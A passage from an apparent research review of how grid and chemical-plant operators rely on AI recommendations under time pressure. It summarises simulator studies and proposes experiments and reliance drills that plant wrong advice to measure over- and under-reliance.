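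Oracle, the software's vendor, loaded a model of the company's grid into its training simulator. Six operators each worked through five outages in random order, three with a proposed plan and two without. A former operator played the field crews and other callers. The researchers classed three of the six as experts, but only one of those three knew that part of the grid well. All six had only recently learned to use the software.

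In most cases, the operators used the plan as a guide and did the switching themselves rather than carrying it out as proposed. Many disagreed with one part of the plan for one of the outages, but in that outage two operators ran three automated switching sequences in quick succession, which the researchers took as a sign of trust. In interviews, most operators saw automation as the future of their work but expected trust to be a problem.

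Burnham and colleagues found no strong indication that the plans made restoration faster. Each outage came either always with a plan or always without one, so the design could not clearly separate the effect of the plans from the difficulty of the outages.

Experts were not faster than novices, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The one expert who knew that part of the grid was slower than average in every outage, while a novice who did not know it was always faster than average. This expert made very sure that he understood every suggestion, which is how an operator would catch a wrong one. But he also had the most trouble finding his way around the software, so his caution cannot explain all of the delay.

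However, Burnham and colleagues conclude from the company's records of 14,776 real outages that experts consistently did better with automation, while novices did better only outside busy periods. But the records did not show whether the automation had operated during a given outage, and better results on automated lines could have other causes, such as the lines' locations.

The researchers expected operators to lose awareness of the grid as outages became more complex and as the software offered plans. They report signs of this, but they inferred it from behaviour and did not measure awareness with and without plans. *To Err is Human* (Burnham, 2016), a presentation of the early findings, describes operators "racing the clock" and making decisions on screen before talking to the field crew. Some opened and closed switches just to see what would happen. The operators may have been treating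 the exercise as a timed game, and it is unclear whether the plans contributed to this behaviour.

A related study measured automation without measuring awareness. Haass, Warrender and colleagues (2015), in *Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid*, used 31 days of control-system logs from a utility in the north-eastern United States. They calculated:

Level of automation = actions by machines ÷ all actions, by machines and people, in a moving ten-minute window

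The level stayed high for several days before a snowstorm, then swung between high and low as automatic devices isolated faults and operators worked to restore power. Haass and colleagues suggest that operators are most vulnerable to complacency when the level is high. They base this on research in other fields, since the logs could not record what the operators knew or noticed.

In one outage, the software was supposed to offer no plan. Because of a technical fault, it gave one of the six operators a plan for a different outage, with switching at a place unrelated to the actual fault. He followed it, and several minutes passed before he noticed the mistake, reversed the changes and began to analyse the real problem.

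The Vermont operator was one of the three whom the researchers classed as experts, though he did not know that part of the grid well. The plan's location should have clashed with everything else he knew about the outage, and recognition-primed decision making ought to expose that kind of error. He noticed it only after acting on the plan. He had to compare the plan with the outage to find the error, whereas the ACAT engineer could see what was wrong with load shedding from the advice itself.

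The researchers excluded this trial from their timing analysis because of the fault, which they had not planned as a test. The operator may have been less careful than he would have been at work because the software was new to him, the simulator had no real customers, and he seemed to be racing to finish. None of the other five operators is known to have received a wrong plan, so it is unknown how many of them would have followed one.

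## What time pressure and workload do to reliance

Time pressure may have contributed to the Vermont operator's mistake, because someone in a hurry may accept a plan without checking that it fits the problem. But it can also lead people to ignore advice. The PNNL engineer found ACAT's advice slower to use than his own method, so a tight deadline would have given him more reason to avoid it.

Time pressure can therefore lead to either over-reliance or disuse. Which one probably depends on how long operators need to check the advice, how long they need to solve the problem without it, and how much time they have left.

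### How long operators have

The PNNL engineer worked from an operations manual that sets deadlines for correcting violations. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* lists the deadlines, again giving voltage as a fraction of its intended value.

| Limit broken | Value | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency high voltage | 1.10 | 30 minutes |
| Normal high voltage | 1.05 | No deadline |
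| Normal low voltage | 0.95 | No deadline |
| Emergency low voltage | 0.92 | 15 minutes |
| Low voltage at which operators may cut off customers | 0.90 | 15 minutes |
| Limit on power transfers that protects the wider grid | – | 15 minutes |

These deadlines apply to violations that contingency analysis predicts, so they begin before any equipment has failed. If the line in question fails, the operator may have much less time.

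The engineer finished 16 of his 17 timed runs within 15 minutes, and the slowest of those 16 took about 12.5 minutes. He also worked alone, whereas an operator has to coordinate a plan with other people before carrying it out. His results are therefore better evidence of how he treated advice with a few minutes to spare than of what he would have done as a deadline ran out.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, looked at time pressure in TenneT's control room. In two sessions, senior and regional operators thought aloud as they made decisions. Their reasoning depended strongly on how much time they had and how predictable the grid was. Operators have plenty of time a day ahead, but the forecast is uncertain; as real time approaches, the forecast improves and time pressure rises. This finding is qualitative,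 and the researchers did not measure reliance.

An operator can test a recommendation thoroughly the evening before, but only against a forecast that may be wrong. The same test would be much more trustworthy close to real time, but the operator may not have time to run it then.

Koster and colleagues propose a different way of working for each stage. A day ahead, the operator and the software explore several weather scenarios without committing to a plan. During the day, they build a set of staggered plans, with further switching in case conditions get worse. In real time, the operator limits the software's search, for example to one region and less than five minutes, to get a single plan quickly. GridOptions was meant to avoid giving operators a single plan, so even its developers seem to accept that comparing many options takes too long in an emergency. In their real-time design, the operator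 still sees the trade-offs before choosing.

Operators may have to act under time pressure more often in future. For *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed and surveyed people who work in or design power-system control rooms. The results suggest that a more volatile grid has already shifted operators' work from monitoring towards action. Nordic grid companies are shortening the trading period from 60 minutes to 15, partly to cope with weather-dependent generation. Yet Svensson reports an expectation that automation will make the work more passive, which would make it harder for operators to step in when a system fails.

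### When hurry leads to each error

The calculation for ACAT compared *R*, the time an operator needs to read, translate and test a recommendation, with *S*, the time needed to solve the problem alone. A deadline adds *T*, the time left.

| Time left | What the operator can do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| *T* is at least *R* + *S* | Check the advice, then solve the problem alone if the advice fails | Little pressure towards either error |
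| *T* covers *R* or *S*, but not both together | Check the advice or solve the problem alone | Depends on which seems likelier to work |
| *T* covers *R* but not *S* | Check the advice | Advice used, with a check |
| *T* covers *S* but not *R* | Solve the problem alone | Advice ignored |
| *T* covers neither | Accept the advice unchecked, or take a drastic step such as cutting off customers | Over-reliance if the advice is wrong |

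Suppose an operator needs 485 seconds to solve a problem alone (the engineer's average on his first runs without ACAT) and 300 seconds to check the advice (an invented figure). With the full 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, the operator can check the advice and still solve the problem alone if the advice fails. With 600 seconds left, there is time for only one of the two. With 400 seconds left, there is time only to check the advice, and with 200 seconds left, there is time for neither.

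If the advice were harder to read and took 600 seconds to check, the operator could not both check it and solve the problem alone, even with the full 15 minutes. With 550 seconds left, the only safe choice would be to ignore the advice and solve the problem alone.

Moderate time pressure should therefore make operators rely more on advice that is quick to check and less on advice that is slow to check. Under extreme time pressure, they cannot check either kind. If a tool showed the simulated result of its plan, *R* would be lower, so operators would have less reason to ignore the advice and could still check it closer to a deadline.

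Accepting advice unchecked can be a sensible choice when no time is left. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *H* the harm done by carrying out a wrong one, and *D* the harm done by the drastic alternative, such as cutting off customers. If a correct recommendation does no harm, accepting unchecked advice does less harm on average when:

*wH* < *D*, or *w* < *D* ÷ *H*

If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, the operator should accept its advice unless a wrong remedy would do more than 50 times as much harm as cutting off customers, which it might on a grid close to collapse.

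The account assumes that operators can judge these times and risks, which is doubtful. An operator who overestimates how long they would need to solve the problem alone will turn to the tool too early. One who doesn't realise that the tool is unreliable in unusual conditions will accept too much of its advice when those conditions arise.

A heavy workload acts partly like a shorter deadline, because other alarms and phone calls take up time. It may also make each check less effective, since a distracted operator can open the right screen without taking it in, as some of the AutoCAMS students did. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review links complacency to having several tasks compete for attention, which supports the idea that a heavy workload reduces checking.

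### A chemical plant with an AI aid

Researchers at Politecnico di Torino, TU Dublin and partner organisations ran an experiment that comes close to these conditions. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, with three screens and 80 possible alarms. As in a grid control room, the operator uses written procedures to respond to alarms, some of which are irrelevant.

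The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some doctoral students, professors and others. They watched a short video and then trained for 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers divided them into four equal groups, each with more support than the one before.

| Group | Alarms ranked by priority | Procedures | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
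| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Everyone worked through the same three scenarios in the same order, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control in the methanol tank fails, so the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen by hand.
2. The tank's main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
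3. A temperature control fails and sets off many alarms. Nobody can repair it from the control room, so the operator has to call a supervisor and stop the reactor from overheating while a field worker deals with the fault.

The aid in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) looks for conflicts between the plant's settings and its readings, such as a low nitrogen flow when the automatic control should be keeping it high. A probabilistic model of the plant then projects the next ten minutes, minute by minute, and picks the actions with the lowest expected cost. This model can give only a range for each setting, so a second model, trained by trial and error, picks an exact value. In the first scenario, the range for the nitrogen flow was 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour and the exact value was 5.6. If the exact value falls outside the range, the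 aid shows only the range.

The aid's first answer was sometimes wrong, though the researchers do not report planting any wrong advice. In the second scenario, it diagnosed a faulty control valve, then corrected itself about ten seconds later when the flow stayed low. In the third, it first recommended controlling the cooling water by hand, which could not work because the manual control had failed too. It then recommended calling the supervisor. The standard response to this fault also begins with manual control, so participants may have seen the first recommendation as ordinary troubleshooting. The researchers do not report how many people followed either first answer, so the experiment gives no over-reliance rate.

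### Faster actions, similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the group that had the aid with the group that had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no aid. They measured reaction time, which is how long people took to make the first control action, and response time, which is how long they took to complete the necessary adjustment. The table gives the averages in seconds for the 21 people in each group.

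| Scenario | Reaction time without aid | Reaction time with aid | Response time without aid | Response time with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2: nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3: temperature control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

People with the aid were faster on every measure. The difference in reaction time was statistically significant in the first two scenarios, but the difference in response time was significant only in the second. In the third and hardest scenario, the aid made no significant difference to reaction time, response time or overall performance.

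The aid seems to have helped people start sooner more than finish sooner. In the first scenario, people without the aid took about a minute on average to get from their first action to the correct setting. Those with the aid took about two and a half minutes, even though it gave them the exact value. They may have been checking the advice or making small adjustments.

Reaction times also varied widely among people with the aid. In the first scenario, the standard deviation was 131 seconds, larger than the average of 107. That suggests that many acted almost at once and a few waited several minutes, perhaps because some followed the aid and others worked through the procedures.

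Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed the same two groups. People with the aid set the controls closer to the values in the operating manual, but the final consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about the same with and without it. Since the times and the consequences come from one experiment, these papers do not independently confirm each other.

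### Workload on paper and in the body

The aid let people act minutes sooner, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in time pressure, mental demand, effort or the overall score on the NASA Task Load Index. Only frustration was lower with the aid. With six ratings, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance about a quarter of the time if the ratings were independent, so this is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that the aid reduced workload. The PNNL engineer's ratings and the GridOptions ratings also provide little evidence of how people use advice.

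Body signals give slightly more support for the idea that the aid reduces workload. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, analysed data from 41 of the participants. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and they were on average 5 to 9% smaller in people with the aid, a statistically significant difference. However, pupils also react to light, and people with the aid looked at a different part of the screen. Pupil size did not differ significantly between the easy and hard scenarios, although a good measure of workload should. Pulse was seven to nine beats a minute lower with the aid, but the differences in pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance were not statistically significant.

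The researchers also tested situation awareness, or how well people understood what was happening. During each scenario, they asked participants about the current problem, their plan and what would happen next. Those with the aid scored significantly lower, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest may come from relying on it too much. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* similarly concludes that more automation lowers mental workload but makes operators slower and less accurate in unusual situations.

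The questions themselves may partly explain the lower scores. Amazu and colleagues write that the questions for people with the aid included what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Someone who understood the plant well but had ignored the suggestion could have scored badly on these. When participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, the two groups did not differ significantly.

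### What people did with the advice

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many people with the aid hardly used it, and many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the aid only when they realised they did not have time to work through the procedures properly. The time account predicts this when advice is quicker to use than the alternative. The aid listed only the necessary actions, while the procedures also included troubleshooting and monitoring steps.

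Other people stopped using the aid because checking it was confusing. They tried to follow the aid and the procedures at the same time, and dropped the aid when the two seemed to conflict. The researchers also saw people overlook a suggestion at first or skip crucial steps in it. The researchers did not count these errors, so it is unclear how common they were or whether people with the aid made more mistakes than people without it.

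Abbas and colleagues used eye-tracking and found that some people looked only at the aid, some only at the procedures, and others used both. Among six people they examined in detail, the one with the most industry experience preferred the procedures and the one with the least preferred the aid. But across all participants, people who were more familiar with control rooms tended to use the aid's suggestions more, so the experiment does not show clearly how experience affects reliance.

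The participant who preferred the procedures also failed to recover the plant, yet gave the aid a higher trust score than the comparison participant, who had used it. Abbas and colleagues think the participant who hadn't used the aid may have realised afterwards that following it would have worked better. If so, the high score reflected regret about not using the aid, and would have misled anyone inferring reliance from it.

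The third scenario is the best evidence on heavy workload. People with the aid rated it as more demanding than the second, took longer to act and opened more procedures. Their settings also differed more from the aid's suggestions. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as people spending more time verifying the advice when the situation was complex. If they are right, overload made people check the advice more and follow it less, the opposite of what people who worry about complacency would expect.

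Fatigue or practice could also have changed how people behaved, because the third scenario always came last. The advice was harder to follow too, because the recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling. Someone who read the value, dealt with another alarm and then adjusted the cooling would be following an outdated recommendation. People may therefore have strayed from the advice because they couldn't keep up with it. The researchers measured the average gap between the suggested and actual settings, which doesn't distinguish this from a decision to reject the advice.

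Participants in the third scenario strayed from human advice too. The supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them attended only to that alarm. Amazu and colleagues think the number of alarms overwhelmed them. An operator in an alarm flood might likewise ignore a tool's good recommendation because other alarms seem to need attention, however much the operator trusts the tool.

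These results can't show whether hurried people follow wrong advice more often than people with time to check. The formaldehyde experiment varied the workload but did not plant errors. The AutoCAMS experiments planted errors, but every student had the same deadlines and side tasks.

The researchers recommend that operators use such an aid only when they can't follow the procedures properly, and follow the procedures the rest of the time so that they keep their understanding of the plant. That makes sense if the aid is nearly always right. If it is wrong more often, operators would mostly use it when they had no time to check it, and would have had little practice in telling its good advice from its bad.

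## The experiment that would measure both errors

No published experiment appears to have combined planted errors, varied deadlines and grid operators. A single simulator study could do so by giving licensed operators recommendations whose quality the experimenters know and recording what they do with each one. It would measure the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance in the same people. It could also compare a single recommendation with several options, and a short deadline with a long one.

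### Licensed operators on their own grid

The participants should be working operators, and the simulator should run a model of their own company's grid. An unfamiliar grid may make both errors more likely and probably added to the PNNL engineer's difficulties.

If the study used familiar grids, participants would have to come from several companies, because few have enough operators for the whole study. Each company has its own network, so experimenters could not plant an identical error in every one. They would have to match the errors by type and by how much harm each does in simulation.

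### What the operators would do

The study could run as follows:

1. Engineers prepare 28 problems for each grid and simulate many possible remedies for each, so they know in advance what every likely plan would do.
2. The experimenters randomly give each operator one version of the tool. One version shows a single plan, and the other shows the same plan among several options.
3. Each operator solves eight problems without advice and 20 with it. Some problems allow 15 minutes and others five.
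4. Of the 20 recommendations, 17 are right. After at least ten right ones, a plausible but wrong one appears, and an obviously wrong one follows later. In the last faulty case, the tool fixes one problem and fails to flag another.
5. The simulation stops when the operator commits to a plan. The operator then reports what the key displays showed, and learns only at the end of the study which advice was wrong.

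At the engineer's average of about eight minutes per problem, the 28 problems would take just under four hours, plus time for questions.

The problems without advice show how often operators would go wrong unaided. Suppose X and Y are two similar problems. Half of the operators would receive wrong advice on X and work on Y without advice, and the other half would do the reverse. Each operator would then give one response to wrong advice and one unaided answer, without seeing any problem twice. This matters because operators remember repeated problems, as the PNNL engineer did when he solved a scenario in zero seconds.

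The comparison also separates bad advice from hard problems:

Errors caused by the advice = share who go wrong with the wrong advice − share who go wrong without advice

In the first AutoCAMS experiment, the difference was about 36 percentage points (43% − 7%). The subtraction matters because, as the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* notes, most studies that found automation bias used prediction tasks, and the difficulty of those tasks can itself increase the bias.

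Recording operators' answers before showing them the advice, as in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, would show which operators the advice misled. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people accept less advice, good or bad, when they have to commit to an answer first. Comparing X and Y avoids that problem but shows only the effect on the group.

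### What each view predicts

The three views predict different results.

| View | Right recommendations | First wrong recommendation | Single plan or several options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators follow wrong advice | Operators use most of them | Many more operators go wrong than without advice | Little difference |
| Operators ignore good advice | Operators often reject or never read them, and do worse as a result | Few operators follow it | Little difference |
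| The form of the advice decides | Use depends on the version | Errors depend on the version | Clear difference |

The first two views could both be partly right, since the same group can make both errors. The third is easier to get wrong, because TenneT's claim holds only if both error rates fall. If one fell and the other rose, as happened in the house-price study, format would matter but the claim would be false.

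In the version with several options, an operator might avoid the wrong plan by luck if it is simply one of four. The experimenters should make the wrong plan look best on the measures the tool displays, such as line loading, but give it a flaw that an operator would find by checking.

The time limits may affect which view the results support. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that some experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments that may explain the conflict. In one, people saw a prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further from wrong predictions. In the other, people saw the recommendation after making their own decision, and those with more time were more likely to switch to it. Hurried people seem to stick with whichever came first, the advice or their own decision. The tool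 should therefore show its advice at the same point in every problem, probably together with the violation, as ACAT did.

### Why most of the advice has to be right

A realistic tool might be wrong 2% of the time, or once in 50 recommendations. At eight minutes per recommendation, an operator would work for almost seven hours to produce one observation about over-reliance. Experimenters therefore plant more errors, but people who keep meeting bad advice learn to distrust the tool. They then catch more errors and reject more good advice than they would at work, so the experiment underestimates over-reliance and overestimates under-reliance.

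Mastrianni and colleagues faced this trade-off in emergency medicine. They gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers 12 simulated cases of injured children and limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The simulated AI was right in nine cases and wrong in three. Providers made more correct decisions with information and recommendations from the AI than with no support, and took no longer. The study's use of experts, a deadline and a condition without AI is a good model. But a grid company would not accept a tool that was wrong nearly that often, so the providers may have been warier than users of a better tool.

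Three of the 20 recommendations proposed above are wrong, which is also a lot. The most important measurement is how an operator responds to the first wrong recommendation after seeing at least ten right ones. Each operator can provide it only once. One failure made the AutoCAMS students much more careful, so an average over several seeded errors would hide that first response.

Withholding feedback helps, but operators who catch the first error will know that the tool has failed, while those who follow the wrong advice won't. The experimenters should analyse the two groups separately after that error. They should also include some uneventful periods, because operators in a simulator expect something to happen.

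Obvious and plausible errors need separate rates too. An obvious error might be a plan that cuts off customers while a nearby generator sits idle. A plausible one might relieve an overloaded line by raising generation that then overloads a smaller line, like the mistake Participant 6 made in PNNL's contingency experiment. Engineers could also collect errors from a working tool by running it in conditions its training didn't cover. Slides by Marot (2022) describe a competition that tested software agents on energy mixes they hadn't trained on. These errors would probably be more like the ones operators will face than errors an experimenter made up.

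The experiment includes the silent failure because following bad instructions is only half of the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, scores people on whether they follow or reject wrong advice. It acknowledges that this captures commission errors but misses omission errors.

### Scoring advice when several answers are right

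A grid problem often has several good remedies, so agreement with the tool is a poor measure of reliance. Suppose the tool recommends raising a generator's output by 200 megawatts, which would overload another line, and the operator avoids the overload by raising it by only 120. A log might still record that the operator followed the advice.

The experimenters should instead score what each plan does to the grid. A plan would count as wrong if it left a violation, created a new one, or cut off customers when a simulated alternative would not have. Plans with less serious flaws could earn partial credit. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) used such a scale for a simulated AI that suggested targets to people. Of eight suggestions, five were the best choice (scored 1), two were mediocre (0.5), and one was the worst (0), for an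 average of 0.75.

With a penalty score like PNNL's, where lower is better, the experimenters could measure the harm of each error in the same units:

Harm from wrong advice = average penalty with the wrong advice − average penalty on the same problem without advice

Loss from unused advice = average penalty of the operators' plans − penalty of the recommended plan, for right recommendations only

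In an invented example, operators average a penalty of 300 with wrong advice and 180 with no advice, so the wrong advice adds 120 points. When the advice is right, their plans average 220 and the tool's plan would have scored 150, so not using it adds 70 points. If their penalty were lower than the tool's, they would have been right to reject its advice. Speed should count too, since a slightly worse plan that is ready five minutes earlier may be the better choice during an emergency.

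### What the operators checked

Logs of the displays that operators opened could show whether they tested a plan before acting. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, a presentation on training in PNNL's simulator, gives two formulas for comparing an operator's steps with the best workflow:

Content accuracy = *TP* ÷ (*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Order accuracy = *L* ÷ *K*

*TP* is the number of steps that appear in both workflows, *FP* is the number of unnecessary steps, and *FN* is the number of missing steps. *K* is the number of steps the two workflows share, and *L* is the length of the longest sequence of shared steps that appears in the same order in both.

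Suppose the best workflow is to open the alarm list, the grid diagram, the voltage display and then the generator display. An operator opens the alarm list, the generator display, the grid diagram and a weather map. Three steps match, the weather map is unnecessary and the voltage display is missing, so content accuracy is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order, so order accuracy is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.

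If only the voltage display reveals a seeded error, an operator who skipped that display could not have found the error, however well they scored on the other checks. An operator who opened it may still not have taken in the reading, as happened to some AutoCAMS students, so the proposed study asks operators what the displays showed. Together, the log of opened displays and the operators' answers would distinguish operators who never checked from those who looked without noticing and those who noticed but followed the advice anyway.

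### How many operators it would take

Suppose *n* operators each meet one seeded error and none of them follows it. The true over-reliance rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* avoid the error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Operators tested, none of whom follows the error | Highest plausible over-reliance rate |
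|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

One operator's perfect record is almost no evidence of how often operators err. Eight senior operators used GridOptions when TenneT evaluated it. If the evaluation had included a wrong plan and all eight had rejected it, a 31% rate of accepting wrong plans would have remained plausible. TenneT still would not have known how those operators would respond to the next plan.

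A small study can reveal serious over-reliance, but showing that a tool is safe takes many more operators. If six of the eight had followed the plan, for example, the true rate would almost certainly be above a third.

The full design has four combinations, from two versions of the tool and two time limits, so bounding the rate below 5% in each would take 4 × 59 = 236 operators. With 15 operators in each combination, the bound would be about 18%.

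Comparing two versions of the tool would also take many operators. If 40% of operators followed the first wrong recommendation with one version and 20% with the other, the experiment would need about 80 operators per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a six-group experiment on academic advising, estimated a similar total, 158 people, to detect a medium-sized effect. It put each person in only one group because trust changes with experience. Operators should see only one version of the tool for the same reason.

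### Why ten trials are not ten operators

The formula assumes that trials are independent, so giving each operator more errors is not a sound way to get a bigger sample. One operator's decisions are related, because a careful person is likely to be careful every time and a trusting person may be fooled every time. If eight operators each reject ten wrong recommendations, the formula with *n* = 80 gives a bound of 3.7%. This is lower than the bound from 59 operators, but it wrongly treats the 80 decisions as independent.

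Statisticians measure this similarity with a number, ρ (rho), which is 0 if knowing one of a person's answers tells you nothing about the others and 1 if it tells you all of them. With *n* operators and *m* trials each, the trials are worth roughly this many independent ones:

Effective sample = *nm* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

| ρ | Effective sample from 8 operators with 10 trials each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
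| 0.2 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 8 |

Suppose two of the eight operators follow every wrong recommendation and the other six follow none. The overall rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Because each operator responds the same way every time, the 95% range should be based on two operators out of eight, which gives about 3% to 65%. Treating the 80 trials as independent would give a range of roughly 16% to 36%, which is too narrow.

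More trials per operator are still useful. The 17 correct recommendations would give a fair estimate of each operator's under-reliance rate and show whether the same person uses advice differently under a short deadline. But extra trials can't replace extra participants when the aim is to predict what other operators will do.

### AI4REALNET's test plan

The EU project AI4REALNET has already built some of what such a study needs. It develops AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control, and its partners include RTE and TenneT. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, describes an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI copes. The plan also covers people's workload, trust and user experience, which the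 project intends to measure on its own platform, InteractiveAI. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* says all the results will come from two validation campaigns.

Those measures alone would not produce a reliance rate, because workload and trust can be at acceptable levels while operators follow bad advice. But the simulated attacks could provide realistic bad advice. If an attack corrupted the tool's input, the experimenters could let the resulting recommendation reach the operator and see whether the operator caught the error. The summary doesn't mention such a test.

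As of May 2026, the project's publication list on CORDIS included the evaluation plan but no results from the validation campaigns. The listed study with grid operators, the GridOptions evaluation, contained no poor advice. The project runs until March 2027, so results may follow.

*AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, describes a plan to combine the software components at RTE in April 2026 and release further versions until the project ends. The interface shows suggestions that operators can adopt and keeps a history of events, so it could presumably log what they do with each suggestion. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that LF Energy, an organisation for open-source energy software, will host the platform. Other researchers could then run experiments on the same tool, which would make their results easier to compare.

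### Training courses as a source of participants

Finding enough operators may be the hardest part, because PNNL's first ACAT trial had only one participant. The training PNNL offers utilities could be an incentive, since Fallon says it counts towards operators' certification with NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Four utilities took part in PNNL's earlier training, in which a trainer paused simulations to ask operators what had changed, what it meant and what would happen next.

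The new course lasts 12 hours and teaches critical thinking skills, such as identifying the relevant information and the assumptions behind a conclusion. It starts with a refresher and a simulated exercise without guidance, continues with lessons and more exercises, and ends with a case study. The researchers plan to log which displays operators open and score those choices with the two formulas above. A separate course on AI literacy teaches operators to judge an AI tool's performance, data and robustness. In one exercise, they compare and sort examples that a model classified correctly or incorrectly, to learn where it tends to fail.

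Fallon doesn't mention any plan to give trainees wrong recommendations, but the course would suit that experiment. The first wrong recommendation belongs in the opening exercise, because a lesson in questioning assumptions would make operators more alert to errors. A second in the final case study could test whether the course helped. That comparison would need a control group that did both exercises without the lessons in between, because encountering one error may make people more vigilant without any teaching. If operators solved the case study together, each team would count as one independent result, whatever its size.

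PNNL would also have a reason to run the test. Its *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid* lists appropriate trust, with little misuse or disuse, among the benefits of studying operators early in a tool's development.

### Planting wrong advice during normal work

A simulator study can measure what operators do when they know they are being studied. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people during their ordinary work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI tool's advice. A user who spots and rejects the mistake passes, and one who acts on it may be relying on the tool too heavily. The drill is similar to the fake scam emails that companies send to see which employees click on them.

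Hunter and colleagues set out five steps. The organisation decides what kind of mistake to plant, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for any harm and then helps the people who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning. In their main example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a small but important medical error. The software stops doctors from sending those drafts.

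Errors that rare would hardly affect operators' trust in a good tool, which would solve the main problem with laboratory experiments. But they would produce little data. A control room that received ten recommendations a day would run a drill about once every 100 days and take more than two years to test each of eight operators once.

The risk is much greater on a live grid than in a doctor's inbox. Hunter and colleagues advise caution where people work under time pressure, make irreversible decisions or have few safeguards, and an operator handling an overload may face all three. A drill could also coincide with a real fault, when the operator most needs correct advice. The software lock in the email example would be hard to use here, because operators at TenneT may give switching instructions by telephone. A supervisor who knew about the drill would have to be listening to stop a mistake.

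For the most dangerous settings, such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues say that drills belong only in a training environment. Real-time grid control probably belongs in that category too. Drills look safer the evening before, when operators are planning for the next day and nobody has to switch anything for hours. A manager could plant a poor strategy then and withdraw it as soon as the operator chose it, but the operator would have plenty of time, so the drill would provide little evidence about emergencies.

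Drills can also do harm even when nobody makes a mistake. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious, turn to unmonitored AI tools, or become so suspicious that they reject good advice. They recommend explaining each drill afterwards to the people involved, and allowing staff to suspend drills when the risk is too high. A drill might also confirm the doubts of operators who already distrust new tools, making them use the tools even less.

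Nobody yet knows how large that effect would be. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with at least 150 medical students, each answering 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors, with feedback after each. If the third group followed bad advice less often but scored lower overall than the second, the planted errors would have made students too suspicious. After one failure, students using AutoCAMS stayed more careful for the rest of the session, but a utility would need to know whether the benefit lasts for months and whether its operators keep using the tool.
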